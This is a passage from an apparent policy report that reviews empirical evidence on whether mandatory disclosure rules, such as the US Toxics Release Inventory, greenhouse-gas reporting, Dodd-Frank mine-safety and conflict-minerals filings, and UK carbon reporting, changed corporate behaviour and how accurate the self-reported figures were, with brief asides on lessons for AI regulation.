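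This result is consistent with Bui and Mayer's, since a drop in home values on a few streets could fail to show up in a ZIP code average. It shows that ordinary people can react to a technical database if the numbers are large, local and in the news, but not that the plants then cleaned up. Bui and Mayer point out that a manufacturer may not care if nearby homes lose value, and may even benefit if it wants cheap land for expansion.

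### The refinery study

Bui's study of oil refineries is the most careful attempt to explain why releases fell in a single industry. Refineries suit such a study because there are few of them, their technology is well understood, and crude oil makes up over 90 percent of their inputs. They can't easily replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, as a paint factory might. Bui combined the refineries' inventory reports with confidential census data on each refinery's purchases, output and spending on pollution control.

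Refineries' total toxic releases to air fell by about 40 percent, or some 42 million pounds, between 1988 and 1995. Their releases to water rose by 54 percent, but this was an increase of less than 3 million pounds. Over roughly the same period, refineries increased production and shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which should have raised releases. From 1987 to 1992 they also used more of the main toxic materials, such as benzene and sulphuric acid, while releasing less of them. Bui concluded that refineries had really improved how they operated, with a small loss of productivity.

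**The share-price method.** Bui then asked whether investors had caused the change, and found a flaw in the earlier event studies. They had calculated the margin of error as if each company's abnormal return were independent evidence. This is reasonable if the companies' news comes out on different days. But the EPA publishes everyone's figures on the same day, so any other news that day, such as a change in the oil price, can move many of the shares together.

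The mistake can be large even if the link between companies is weak. If *N* companies have abnormal returns with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean return is

(σ² / *N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

The earlier studies in effect set ρ to zero, which leaves only σ²/*N*. With 436 companies, as in Hamilton's sample, a correlation of just 0.02 (a hypothetical value, not an estimate from the data) would make the expression in square brackets 9.7. The true margin of error would then be about three times the calculated one (√9.7 ≈ 3.1), so a result that looked highly significant could easily be due to chance.

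Bui first applied the old method to oil companies and found a loss like those in earlier studies. Companies with reporting refineries had an abnormal return of about −0.7 percent on the first release day. To deal with the problem in that method, Bui then treated all the reporting companies as a single portfolio and compared it with a portfolio of oil companies that did not report. The reporting portfolio had a significant abnormal return on only four of 50 days around the data releases, and two of those were gains. Companies that reported higher toxic releases than the year before did no worse than those that reported lower ones.

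This removes the evidence that investors pushed refineries to clean up. It also weakens, but does not refute, the earlier studies of other industries, which share the flaw. Investors may have cared more about chemical companies, which reported the largest releases of any industry.

**State rules.** Bui next compared states. Some added nothing to the federal inventory, some added further reporting, technical help or grants, and some set a numerical goal for cutting toxic releases across the state, ranging from 10 to 70 percent. Extra reporting and help made no detectable difference, but numerical goals did. Refineries in states with a goal released about 7.7 pounds a year less for each barrel of daily capacity than refineries in states that added nothing, after allowing for how dirty they were at the start. The average for all refineries was only 8.8 pounds.

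The goals may not explain the whole gap. Refineries in the states with goals started with much higher releases, so they had more easy cuts to make, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for that advantage. But those refineries were also cleaner after the goal took effect than before, which fits the view that the goals mattered.

Bui therefore thinks the inventory most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the figures to justify and design stricter rules. A state cannot easily order a 50 percent cut in pollution that nobody has measured. On this account, the refineries were responding to those rules rather than to publicity.

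The last part of the study examines Clean Air Act rules that are separate from the inventory. These rules limit common pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, and counties that fail to meet the national standards face much tougher requirements. Refineries in those counties released about 2.6 fewer pounds of toxic material per barrel of daily capacity, a difference of roughly 30 percent of the average. Refineries that spent more on running their controls for common air pollutants also released smaller amounts of toxic material into the air. Equipment and practices meant for common pollutants were evidently reducing toxic releases too.

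Bui concludes that people had overrated disclosure and underrated conventional regulation. The study does not estimate what share of the fall each cause explains, and it covers one heavily regulated industry, where spillovers from air-pollution rules are probably larger than elsewhere. It still undermines the claim that publicity alone shamed companies into cleaning up.

### Greenhouse-gas reporting

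The effect of disclosure is easier to test in a newer American programme. Since 2010 the EPA has required large industrial facilities, usually those that emit more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, to report their emissions annually. Like the inventory, the programme does not limit emissions. But when it began, researchers already had data on some similar facilities outside it, which they lacked for the inventory, so they could compare changes in the two groups (a difference-in-differences design).

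Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American industrial facilities, excluding power plants, with Canadian ones, which had been reporting under a separate scheme since 2004. The two groups' emissions moved in parallel until the EPA first published the American data in January 2012. Over the next two years, American emissions fell 7.9 percent relative to Canadian ones. Companies do not seem to have achieved this by moving production abroad, because the cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, where moving is hard. They increased their capital spending, which suggests they bought better equipment.

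Tomar thinks managers used the published data to compare their own facilities with similar ones. Facilities that had emitted more than their peers for the same output later made larger cuts. This pattern appeared only when Tomar measured the gap with figures already published at the time, not with newer, unpublished ones. Emissions also became more alike within each industry. Similarly, managers had told Cohen a decade earlier that they closely watched their competitors' figures in the toxics inventory to see where their own company ranked.

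Fear of regulation appears to have given the facilities a reason to act. The effect was larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, and Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Much as in Bui's account of the refineries, companies seem to have worried more about what governments might do with the figures than about what the public thought of them.

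Tomar's most important result for AI is that emissions did not fall significantly when facilities began measuring them and reporting them privately. Facilities started measuring in 2010 and sent their first reports to the EPA in September 2011, several months before the public saw them. Tomar compared their emissions with estimates for 2008 and 2009. The result is a discouraging precedent for California's internal-use risk summaries, which are also confidential. It isn't conclusive, because the earlier emissions are estimates, the private phase was short, and the EPA had no power under the programme to demand cuts. But facilities knew that publication was coming, which should have encouraged them to start cutting early, and they don't appear to have done so.

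Power plants provide a second test. Their emissions data were already public before 2010 but scattered and hard to use, so the new programme mainly made the data easier to find and compare. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared plants that had to report with plants that did not, from 2004 to 2018. Reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 percent relative to the others, and plants owned by listed companies cut theirs by about 10 percent.

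Cheap natural gas may explain some of this. Its price fell during the period, and coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely than exempt ones to switch fuel. Yang and colleagues reply that cheap gas would not explain why a plant just above the reporting threshold should switch more readily than one just below it. That is a fair point about plants near the threshold, but their main comparison includes plants of every size, and large coal plants may have had other reasons to switch.

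They also found that companies with plants on both sides of the threshold behaved strategically, making the reporting plants cleaner and the exempt plants dirtier. Emission rates at the exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 percent. In tons, the increase was probably much smaller than those percentages suggest. For example, a 7 percent cut at a plant emitting a million tons would save 70,000 tons, while a 50 percent increase at a plant emitting 15,000 tons would add 7,500. Still, the companies' published figures would have overstated their progress, and readers could not have detected this from those figures alone.

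The apparent effect also depends on the measure used. In a company-level study of the same programme, Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that affected companies improved their carbon intensity relative to unaffected ones, but not their absolute emissions. A company can become more efficient and still emit as much as before if it grows.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the reporting requirement for most industries. Ending a programme is, in principle, another way to test whether it worked, because emissions should rise again if publicity was holding them down. But when facilities stop reporting, researchers lose the data they need to check this. Power plants are an exception because they also report their emissions under other rules.

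### How much of the fall disclosure can claim

Nobody has measured how much of the 45 percent fall in toxic releases the inventory caused, and without data from before 1987, probably nobody will. The greenhouse-gas studies, which found that disclosure cut carbon emissions by 7 or 8 percent, give a rough idea of what publicity can do on its own. A direct effect of that size on toxic releases would account for less than a fifth of the fall. The real effect could have been larger, because toxic chemicals frighten people more than carbon dioxide does and companies had six years to respond instead of two, or smaller, because some of the reported improvement may have come from moving waste elsewhere.

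The inventory deserves more credit if its indirect effects count. The 33/50 scheme and the states' numerical goals both depended on its figures, and the refinery study suggests that the goals achieved a good deal. But these effects required a government willing to set targets and figures suitable for them. Disclosure probably caused a minority of the fall by itself and contributed to more of it by giving regulators figures they could use to set targets.

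## Were the reported pollution figures accurate?

The 45 percent fall in toxic releases is based on figures that plants calculated and reported themselves. The EPA does not measure the releases, and the law lets plants estimate them. Some of the fall could therefore reflect changes in how plants calculated their releases, or in which plants had to report.

### How a plant arrives at its figure

Congress did not require plants to install monitoring equipment for the inventory. A plant that already monitors its releases under another law can use those readings. Otherwise it may make a reasonable estimate using one of several methods.

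One way to estimate a release is to multiply the amount of an activity by an "emission factor", an average release rate for that kind of process. A factory that uses 100,000 pounds of solvent a year and applies a factor of 5 percent reports a release of 5,000 pounds. If its engineers later adopt a factor of 3 percent, perhaps for good reasons, the reported release falls to 3,000 pounds, although the factory runs exactly as before.

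Another method is a mass balance. The plant adds up how much of the chemical came in, subtracts what left in products and waste, and assumes that the rest escaped. This can work for a factory that cleans metal parts with solvent, because most of the solvent evaporates. It fails when the release is a tiny part of a large flow. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* describes a plant that made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day. Its inputs and outputs matched to within 1 percent, which left 50,000 pounds a day unexplained, but calculations backed by monitoring put its emissions at 191 pounds. For two other chemical plants, a mass balance gave an impossible figure of minus 189,000 pounds. The study favored direct measurement but noted that some listed chemicals might lack a satisfactory way to measure them.

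John Dombrowski, then associate director of the inventory programme, told a workshop that engineering estimates were sometimes probably better than the monitoring data plants collected (recorded in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions*, 2004). He also said that plants could revise or withdraw past reports without any set limit, so the figures for a given year can change long after the EPA publishes them. A company may have honest reasons to switch methods or correct an old report, but either can make reported pollution fall when actual pollution hasn't.

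### Reductions on paper

Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, use the term "paper changes" for changes in a plant's reported figures that don't reflect a change in what the plant did. For example, a plant might report recycling a chemical on site one year, then decide the next year that the same activity was "in-process recovery", which it did not have to report. The reporting instructions did not define in-process recovery, so each plant could choose its own definition.

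Natan and Miller (*Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, 1998) surveyed plants by telephone about their reported reductions to find out how common such changes were. According to Graham and Miller, paper changes accounted for half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 (Catherine Miller worked on both articles).

This does not mean that half of the fall in releases was fictional, because "waste" in the inventory is a much broader category that includes chemicals a plant recycles or treats, and the survey covered only part of the period. The survey also relied on phone interviews with plant staff. Few managers would volunteer that an improvement existed only on paper, so the true share may have been higher than half.

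A change in reporting can also make pollution look worse. For the 1994 reports, the pulp and paper industry's trade association used new methods to estimate methanol emissions, and the figures for some mills rose as much as tenfold. In earlier years, those mills had presumably released far more methanol than they reported. Such changes mattered enough to the industry to merit a conference paper on their impact, *Sara 313 Reporting* (Someshwar and Jain, 1999).

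Most of the fall in reported releases came early, when the figures were least reliable. Total releases fell by 37 percent from 1988 to 1993, but by only 10 percent over the next five years. Graham and Miller suggest that some companies began with cautious, high estimates and then switched to actual measurements, which would have made their releases appear to drop suddenly. EPA officials explained the slowdown differently, saying that companies made the cheap and easy cuts first and that a booming economy then pushed production up. Both are plausible, and the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

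### Comparing the reports with the air

The EPA also runs monitors that measure the concentration of some chemicals in the air. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared these readings with the air emissions that plants had reported. They found that large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the measured concentrations.

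Some mismatch is likely even if every plant reports honestly, because a monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby. In 1998 the EPA attributed only 24 percent of toxic air pollution to manufacturers and other large sources, 41 percent to vehicles, and the rest to small businesses and other scattered sources. If factories contribute 24 percent of a chemical at some monitor and halve their emissions, the reading falls by only 12 percent. More traffic could easily offset a fall of that size. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt the reported falls, but it can't show how much of them was false.

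### The digit test

De Marchi and Hamilton's other test looks for signs of inaccuracy in the reported numbers themselves. In many large collections of figures that range from very small to very large, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers whose first digit is *d* is

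log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

For *d* = 1 this is log₁₀(2), or about 30 percent. The shares then fall steadily:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

A rough explanation is that quantities that grow and shrink by percentages spend more time at values that begin with 1. A plant that releases 1,000 pounds has to double its releases before the first digit changes to 2. A plant that releases 9,000 pounds needs an increase of only 11 percent to reach 10,000, where the first digit becomes 1 again.

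People who make up numbers rarely reproduce this pattern, so investigators use the law to look for financial fraud. But some accurate data don't follow it either. Adult heights in centimetres, for example, nearly all begin with 1. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore compared reported emissions with air-monitor readings. If the measured concentrations of a chemical began most often with 1 and progressively less often with higher digits, they expected its reported emissions to follow a similar pattern.

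The digits in plants' reported air emissions of lead and nitric acid did not follow the expected pattern, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that these estimates were inaccurate. Both chemicals are heavily regulated, which may give plants a reason to shade their figures, but the digits can't show whether the inaccuracies were deliberate. An engineer who rounds every estimate to the nearest 500 pounds would also disturb the pattern, without meaning to deceive anyone.

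In 2001 the EPA cut the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law to compare reports from before and after the change, and concluded that the new rule had made the reports significantly more accurate. This puzzled them, because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently both fallen. They suggest that companies had invested in meeting the rule's specific requirements, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead.

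If they are right, a more demanding reporting rule can improve accuracy without tougher enforcement. But the rule also changed who reported. The number of plants reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444 in one year, and many of the new ones presumably handled small amounts. Figures that cover a wider range tend to fit Benford's law better whether or not they are accurate, and this effect is hard to separate from better reporting.

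Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024) reported the most favourable result in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*. They tested total releases from 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flooding. The share of totals beginning with each digit differed from the share expected under Benford's Law by only about a third of a percentage point on average. They saw no sign of widespread errors or manipulation, but cautioned that the test could not confirm any individual figure.

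This is compatible with the 2006 result, because Osiecki and colleagues added together all the chemicals at each site, while de Marchi and Hamilton looked at each chemical separately. If a plant releases 50,000 pounds of solvents and 300 pounds of lead, even a very inaccurate lead figure will barely change the total.

The digit test also misses some of the most important kinds of error. Benford's law holds whether plants report in pounds or kilograms, because multiplying every figure by the same number leaves the overall pattern intact. So the figures would still pass if every plant reported exactly half of its true releases, or if an industry switched to a lower emission factor.

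The test also can't catch a misplaced decimal point, because the first digit stays the same. In 2017 the European pollution register listed 693,000 kilograms of chromium released to water by the Delimara power plant, when the true figure was probably 693, according to *Environmental ranking of European industrial facilities by toxicity and global warming potentials*. The European Environment Agency noticed the error because the figure was so large, but it generally has to ask the member state to correct such entries.

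### Plants that dropped below the threshold

A plant can also disappear from the data while it continues to pollute, if the amount of a chemical it handles falls below the federal reporting threshold. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for manufacturing or processing and 10,000 pounds for other uses, such as cleaning.

Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 2,000 of them. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and stops reporting. If it still releases the same proportion, its releases are now

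2,000 × (24,000 / 26,000) ≈ 1,846 pounds.

The real fall is about 154 pounds, but the inventory total falls by 2,000 pounds, 13 times as much. The other 1,846 pounds go unreported every year until the plant crosses the threshold again.

This also distorts comparisons between plants. If a neighbouring plant still processes 26,000 pounds but installs better equipment and cuts its releases from 2,000 pounds to 1,000, its reduction is more than six times the first plant's, and it now pollutes less. Yet a ranking based on the inventory would put it behind the first plant, which appears to release nothing.

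*What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) estimates how much this matters in Massachusetts, where state law requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. Once a plant exceeds the federal threshold for one chemical, a lower threshold of 10,000 pounds applies to every other listed chemical it uses. The state's form also includes an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical.

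An earlier version of the study, which Bennear published as Lori Snyder in the 2004 EPA proceedings, identifies 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported a chemical one year but not the next. Plants gave a reason in about a third of these cases. Of those that answered, 66 percent said they still used the chemical but had fallen below the reporting threshold. Only 5 percent said they had eliminated it without a substitute, and 7 percent said they had switched to a different chemical.

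Bennear used these answers to predict why the other plants had stopped reporting, based mainly on how close they had been to the threshold and how much they had released. Bennear then estimated how much the plants that had fallen below the threshold were still releasing. The assumptions ranged from the plants releasing nothing to the plants releasing their last reported amount every year for the rest of the decade.

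Reported releases, including waste sent elsewhere, fell by 54 percent between 1991 and 1999. Under the second assumption, the real fall was 31 percent, which is the basis for Bennear's main finding that up to 40 percent of the reported decline may have come from plants dropping below the threshold. If unreported releases shrank at the same rate as reported ones, the real fall was 36 percent.

The 40 percent figure is an upper limit, and it depends heavily on the predictions for plants that gave no reason for stopping. When Bennear counted only plants that had said they were below the threshold, the share of the decline that could be false was about 15 percent. But the assumption that releases stayed constant may not be as extreme as it seems. In the 287 cases where a plant fell below the threshold and later resumed reporting, its releases were on average 796 pounds higher than when it had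 stopped.

The missing releases distorted rankings more than trends. Bennear sorted the plants into four equal groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, with and without those releases. Leaving them out put up to 45 percent of plants in the wrong group. Errors were most common among the plants that looked cleanest. Up to two-thirds of the plants in the cleanest group belonged in a dirtier one, while about a quarter of those in the dirtiest group belonged in a cleaner one. Even on the strictest count, up to a third of the apparently cleanest plants were in the wrong group. A regulator could therefore use the inventory to find dirty plants with some confidence, but should be more cautious about using it to choose model plants.

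*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the research project, calls these results evidence of a "strategic response" to the threshold. The data show that plants dropped below the threshold, but not that they did so to avoid reporting. A plant might use less of a chemical because its price rose, an order fell through, or Massachusetts was pressing companies to use fewer toxic chemicals. The effect on the published figures is the same whatever the motive. Any reporting threshold can create this kind of error, including the computing threshold in the AI laws.

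Bennear warns against applying the Massachusetts percentages to the whole country. Plants there released about 23,000 pounds on average, compared with 166,000 elsewhere, so they were probably closer to the threshold and more likely to fall below it. But the higher federal threshold for processing could leave more releases unreported in other states. The 2001 lead rule gives some idea of how much a threshold can leave out. In its first year, reported lead releases rose by 69 million pounds, or almost a fifth, and about half of the increase came from plants that had not reported lead the year before. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost companies $80 million in that first year.

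Adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form, as Bennear recommends, would be a cheaper improvement. Researchers can also check whether a policy reduced both the total releases that plants report and the number of chemicals they report. If only the total falls, the plants are less likely to have simply stopped reporting.

### A second measurement

Before publishing the inventory, the EPA checks it by contacting the plants with the largest reported changes. This can catch typing errors, but it mostly means asking the company that reported the figures whether they are right. The National Academies study points out a similar problem with technical checks. If a plant calculated its releases by mass balance, another mass balance can't confirm the result, because it would repeat the same mistakes.

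Researchers found the problems by using information from outside the inventory. Natan and Miller asked plants what had changed. Bennear used figures on chemical use that the federal programme did not collect. Companies supplied this information too, but the researchers or the state decided what to ask for. A plant cannot easily hide that it has dropped out of the inventory if it must also explain why.

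Researchers can sometimes check the emissions a plant reports to the inventory against separate data on its operations. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* tries this for mercury from American coal-fired power plants by calculating the emission factor that each plant's report implies. A plant with an implausibly low factor may be unusually clean, or it may have underreported. The method is still preliminary, and scientists have no standard tools for checking old data in pollution registers.

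The EPA's air monitors provided the most independent check, although they also picked up pollution from traffic and small businesses. A company could lower its reported emissions by changing a formula, but the monitors' readings would fall only if the air became cleaner.

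## Did new items in corporate filings change how companies behave?

Nobody measured toxic releases nationally before the inventory began, so its effect is hard to isolate. Corporate filings offer better tests. Since 2010, lawmakers have added several items to corporate filings for social reasons, and in some cases a government body had already been collecting the same information for years. Researchers can compare how companies behaved before and after such a rule, and how they behaved relative to similar companies the rule doesn't cover.

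Filings also reach people who can act on them. Investors, lenders and analysts read a company's annual report, the 10-K, because they have money at stake. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it, so they can't easily claim that they never saw a figure in it.

### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's coal mine, Upper Big Branch in West Virginia. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that also requires SEC-registered mine owners to report their safety citations and injuries in every annual and quarterly report (10-K and 10-Q). They must also file a Form 8-K, the form for sudden news, whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", which is issued for a particularly serious safety breach.

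Almost all of this information was already public. Mine operators already had to report it to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which put it on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could therefore isolate the effect of repeating public facts in a more prominent document.

They compared changes at mines owned by SEC-registered companies with changes at other mines. For example, if citations fell by 20 percent at the SEC-registered companies' mines and by 10 percent at the other mines, the SEC-registered companies' mines would have 0.80/0.90, or 89 percent, of the citations expected had they followed the other mines' trend. This is a relative fall of 11 percent.

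Citations fell by roughly 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the four researchers worked. An early version of the study put both declines at about 11 percent.

These results are harder to dismiss as changes on paper than the falls in the toxics inventory. Government inspectors issue the citations, and the study counted them per hour of inspection, so the fall does not simply reflect fewer inspections. Companies report their own injuries and might have left some out, but the similar fall in citations suggests that the mines became safer. Labour productivity also fell by 0.9 percent relative to the other mines, a drop that could come from stopping machines to repair them but not from leaving injuries out of reports.

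The explosion may have alarmed listed companies more than private ones, since their shareholders had just seen a disaster at a listed mine owner. If so, some of the improvement would have happened without the new filings.

### Investors or managers?

Christensen and colleagues think the filings worked by drawing investors' attention to safety. They call SEC forms "effectively the billboards of the financial community". By contrast, many investors may never have looked at the mine agency's website or been able to understand its data.

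Share prices give this some support. According to Chicago Booth, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the website than when it appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order if the company had disclosed it in an 8-K. The effect was particularly strong among funds that invest on ethical grounds.

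*Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, another early version of the study, found that disclosing an imminent danger order reduced a company's value by a modest 0.39 percent on average, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. Awuah-Offei (2020), in *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, compared mining companies with similar companies and found no significant share-price reaction, but called the result preliminary and wanted to test more disclosures. The flaw that Bui found in the pollution studies matters less here, because mines receive danger orders on different days.

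This evidence is of limited help on scheduled disclosure. The share-price and mutual-fund results both concern 8-Ks, which companies file when certain events occur, not on a schedule. The same law required companies to start filing 8-Ks and to add safety records to their scheduled reports, so the study can't show how much of the safety improvement came from the scheduled reports alone.

Executives may also have contributed to the change, regardless of what investors thought. Having to certify a quarterly filing that listed every citation may have led them to start asking mine managers about the citations. This would produce the same fall in injuries, and the study can't rule it out.

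### Conflict minerals

Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act had the far more ambitious aim of reducing funding for armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These groups were making money from tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, metals used in phones, cars and many other products. Congress hoped that companies required to investigate and disclose where their metals came from would stop buying from mines that financed the fighting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Real Effects of Conflict Minerals Disclosures* describes the rule as a shift in the SEC's role, from protecting investors to protecting other people affected by companies.

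The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and companies filed their first annual reports in 2014 on a separate form called Form SD. A company whose products need any of the four metals must make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by surveying its suppliers. If it has reason to believe the metals came from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries, and not from scrap, it must investigate further.

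Ten years later, most companies still couldn't say where their metals came from. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) analysed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023 for GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of its reviews required by the law. Its estimates, which have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, imply that out of every 100 companies that filed:

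- 94 carried out the fuller investigation.
- 58 of those could not determine whether their metals came from the region.
- 31 concluded that the metals might have come from there.
- 14 said they could tell whether their metals had financed armed groups, and all 14 said that they had not.

The last figure is suspicious, although it could be accurate if the companies that traced their metals most carefully also bought them responsibly. A company that found it was financing a militia would have a strong reason to change suppliers before it filed, as Congress wanted, or to report that it couldn't be sure.

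Companies did get better at the first stage. In 2023, 63 percent reached a preliminary conclusion about where their metals came from, up from 49 percent in 2015. But a manufacturer may have around 1,000 suppliers, and *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can determine a metal's origin once a smelter has melted and refined it. Even the US Department of Commerce could not determine which smelters' metals had financed armed groups.

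**What companies bought.** Conflict-minerals reports seem to have affected purchasing. An industry programme audits smelters and certifies those that use only conflict-free minerals. Baik and colleagues found that the share of certified smelters in companies' reports gradually rose after 2014, and that more companies bought from a smelter, directly or through suppliers, once it was certified. Companies whose reports were downloaded more often from the SEC's database were more likely to move towards certified smelters. The downloads alone don't show that publicity caused the change, because campaigners may have both downloaded those reports and put pressure on the companies in other ways.

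Certificates also depend on accurate tracing of the minerals. GAO cites a 2022 investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which reported that the most widely used tracing scheme had allowed minerals from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups, to be tagged as coming from approved ones.

GAO found no sign that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It used data on battles and attacks from 2004 to 2022 to compare the areas most affected by the rule with those less affected. In affected areas with small-scale gold mines, the monthly likelihood of a violent event rose by 43 to 95 percent compared with the average before mid-2010. The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its results.

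Armed groups seem to have moved from tantalum, tin and tungsten to gold, which is easier to smuggle and harder to trace. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule doesn't reach. Some miners may have joined armed groups because they lost their jobs. GAO describes a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem that found employment at mines for those three metals had fallen by 42 to 51 percent.

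The rule may not be solely to blame. GAO counted a territory as affected if it had a mine on a US government map of conflict areas or lay in one of three provinces where Congo's president banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011. The ban could also have pushed armed groups towards other areas, but it lasted only six months, and GAO's data cover the next eleven years. Experts told GAO that the conflict has many causes and that they wouldn't expect a disclosure rule alone to make much difference.

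Baik and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared mining areas in the ten countries under the rule with other areas. After companies started filing, conflicts in those mining areas fell by about 35 percent relative to the other areas.

Much of the disagreement may come from the different starting points. GAO compared violence with its level before July 2010, when Congress passed the law and companies began to react. Baik and colleagues' data start in 2010, so their "before" period includes the years when companies were already pulling out of the region. If violence rose after 2010 and fell back after 2014, GAO could find no improvement on the original level while Baik and colleagues found a large fall. Baik and colleagues also based their main estimate on large industrial mines, whereas GAO studied small ones.

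When Baik and colleagues looked only at small mines in eastern Congo, they too found more conflict around gold, though the evidence was weak. They also found that conflict fell where tantalum, tin and tungsten mines were common, but GAO generally did not. The rule therefore probably changed what companies bought and where armed groups operated, without making eastern Congo more peaceful overall.

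### Carbon in British annual reports

In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to disclose their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. They must report direct emissions, such as those from their own furnaces, and indirect emissions from the electricity and heat they buy. They must also relate the total to a measure of their activity, such as sales. The board approves the report, an auditor reviews it, and directors can be fined if they recklessly fail to comply.

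As with the mines, much of the information was already public. Large industrial sites in the European Union's carbon market had to report their direct emissions to a public register after an outside verifier checked them. But before annual reports gave a company's total, anyone who wanted it had to find out which sites the company owned and add up their emissions.

Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, similarly added up the register's figures from 2009 to 2018 for 24 British companies and about 100 listed companies in other EU countries. This let them compare emissions before and after the rule using the same measure, without relying on the companies' annual reports. They left out power stations, because Britain had imposed an extra carbon charge on them in the same year, and sites that had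 closed.

The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. Emissions also fell relative to sales and production costs, so the companies had not simply produced less. Their gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, did not change significantly. Companies with many sites, several lines of business or a large share of their emissions abroad made smaller cuts.

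The 8 percent is an average of companies' percentage changes, so a small emitter counts as much as a large one. Half of the British observations were below about 47,000 tons a year, but the average was over 800,000 because a few companies emitted far more than the rest. An 8 percent cut is less than 4,000 tons at a company that emits 47,000, and 80,000 tons at one that emits a million. The total reduction depends mostly on what the largest emitters did, which can't be determined from the average.

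Every company subject to the rule was British, so anything else that affected British industry differently after 2013, such as the 2016 vote to leave the EU, could be mistaken for an effect of disclosure. Downar and colleagues allowed for differences in economic output, producer prices and industry trends, but with only 24 companies, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result. A company could also cut its direct emissions by closing its own generator and buying electricity. The annual report would show the extra indirect emissions, but the study did not measure them.

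Estimates of the fall in emissions vary considerably. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020), put it at 14 to 18 percent and found that production costs rose 9 percent, which higher sales almost offset. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a fall of about 16 percent, but used companies' voluntary disclosures and estimates from private data providers. The 8 percent figure is more credible because it comes from verified emissions.

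People involved in carbon reporting were less impressed. Tang and Demeritt's *Climate Change and Mandatory Carbon Reporting* (2018) examined the reporting of 176 large companies, drew on 60 interviews and found limited evidence that reporting was driving substantial cuts in emissions. Environmental Finance's *Will mandatory carbon reporting drive change?* describes a smaller set of interviews, in which 18 of 20 people said that outsiders had shown no more interest since reporting became mandatory. Seven said that their company considered its emissions financially immaterial.

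Interviewees might have trouble noticing an 8 percent cut spread over several years, or attributing it to a reporting rule. But if outsiders' interest didn't increase, their pressure probably didn't cause the cut. Managers may have worried about future criticism, or paid more attention to emissions once the board had to approve the total. Tomar found a similar fall in emissions at American facilities, also with little sign of public pressure.

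### Costs and ways out

Disclosure rules can be expensive even if they don't require a company to change anything else. The chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on conflict-minerals reporting. That is about $537,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. The estimate dates from the second year of reporting, so it probably includes one-time start-up costs.

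Some of the costs come from the change in conduct itself. Downar and colleagues cite a 2018 study of China by Chen and co-authors, which found that water pollution and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in cities where companies had to publish social-responsibility reports, but the companies became less profitable. The lost productivity at American mines was a similar cost. Comparing percentages can't settle whether the reduction in injuries justified that loss, because the answer depends on how much one values the injuries avoided.

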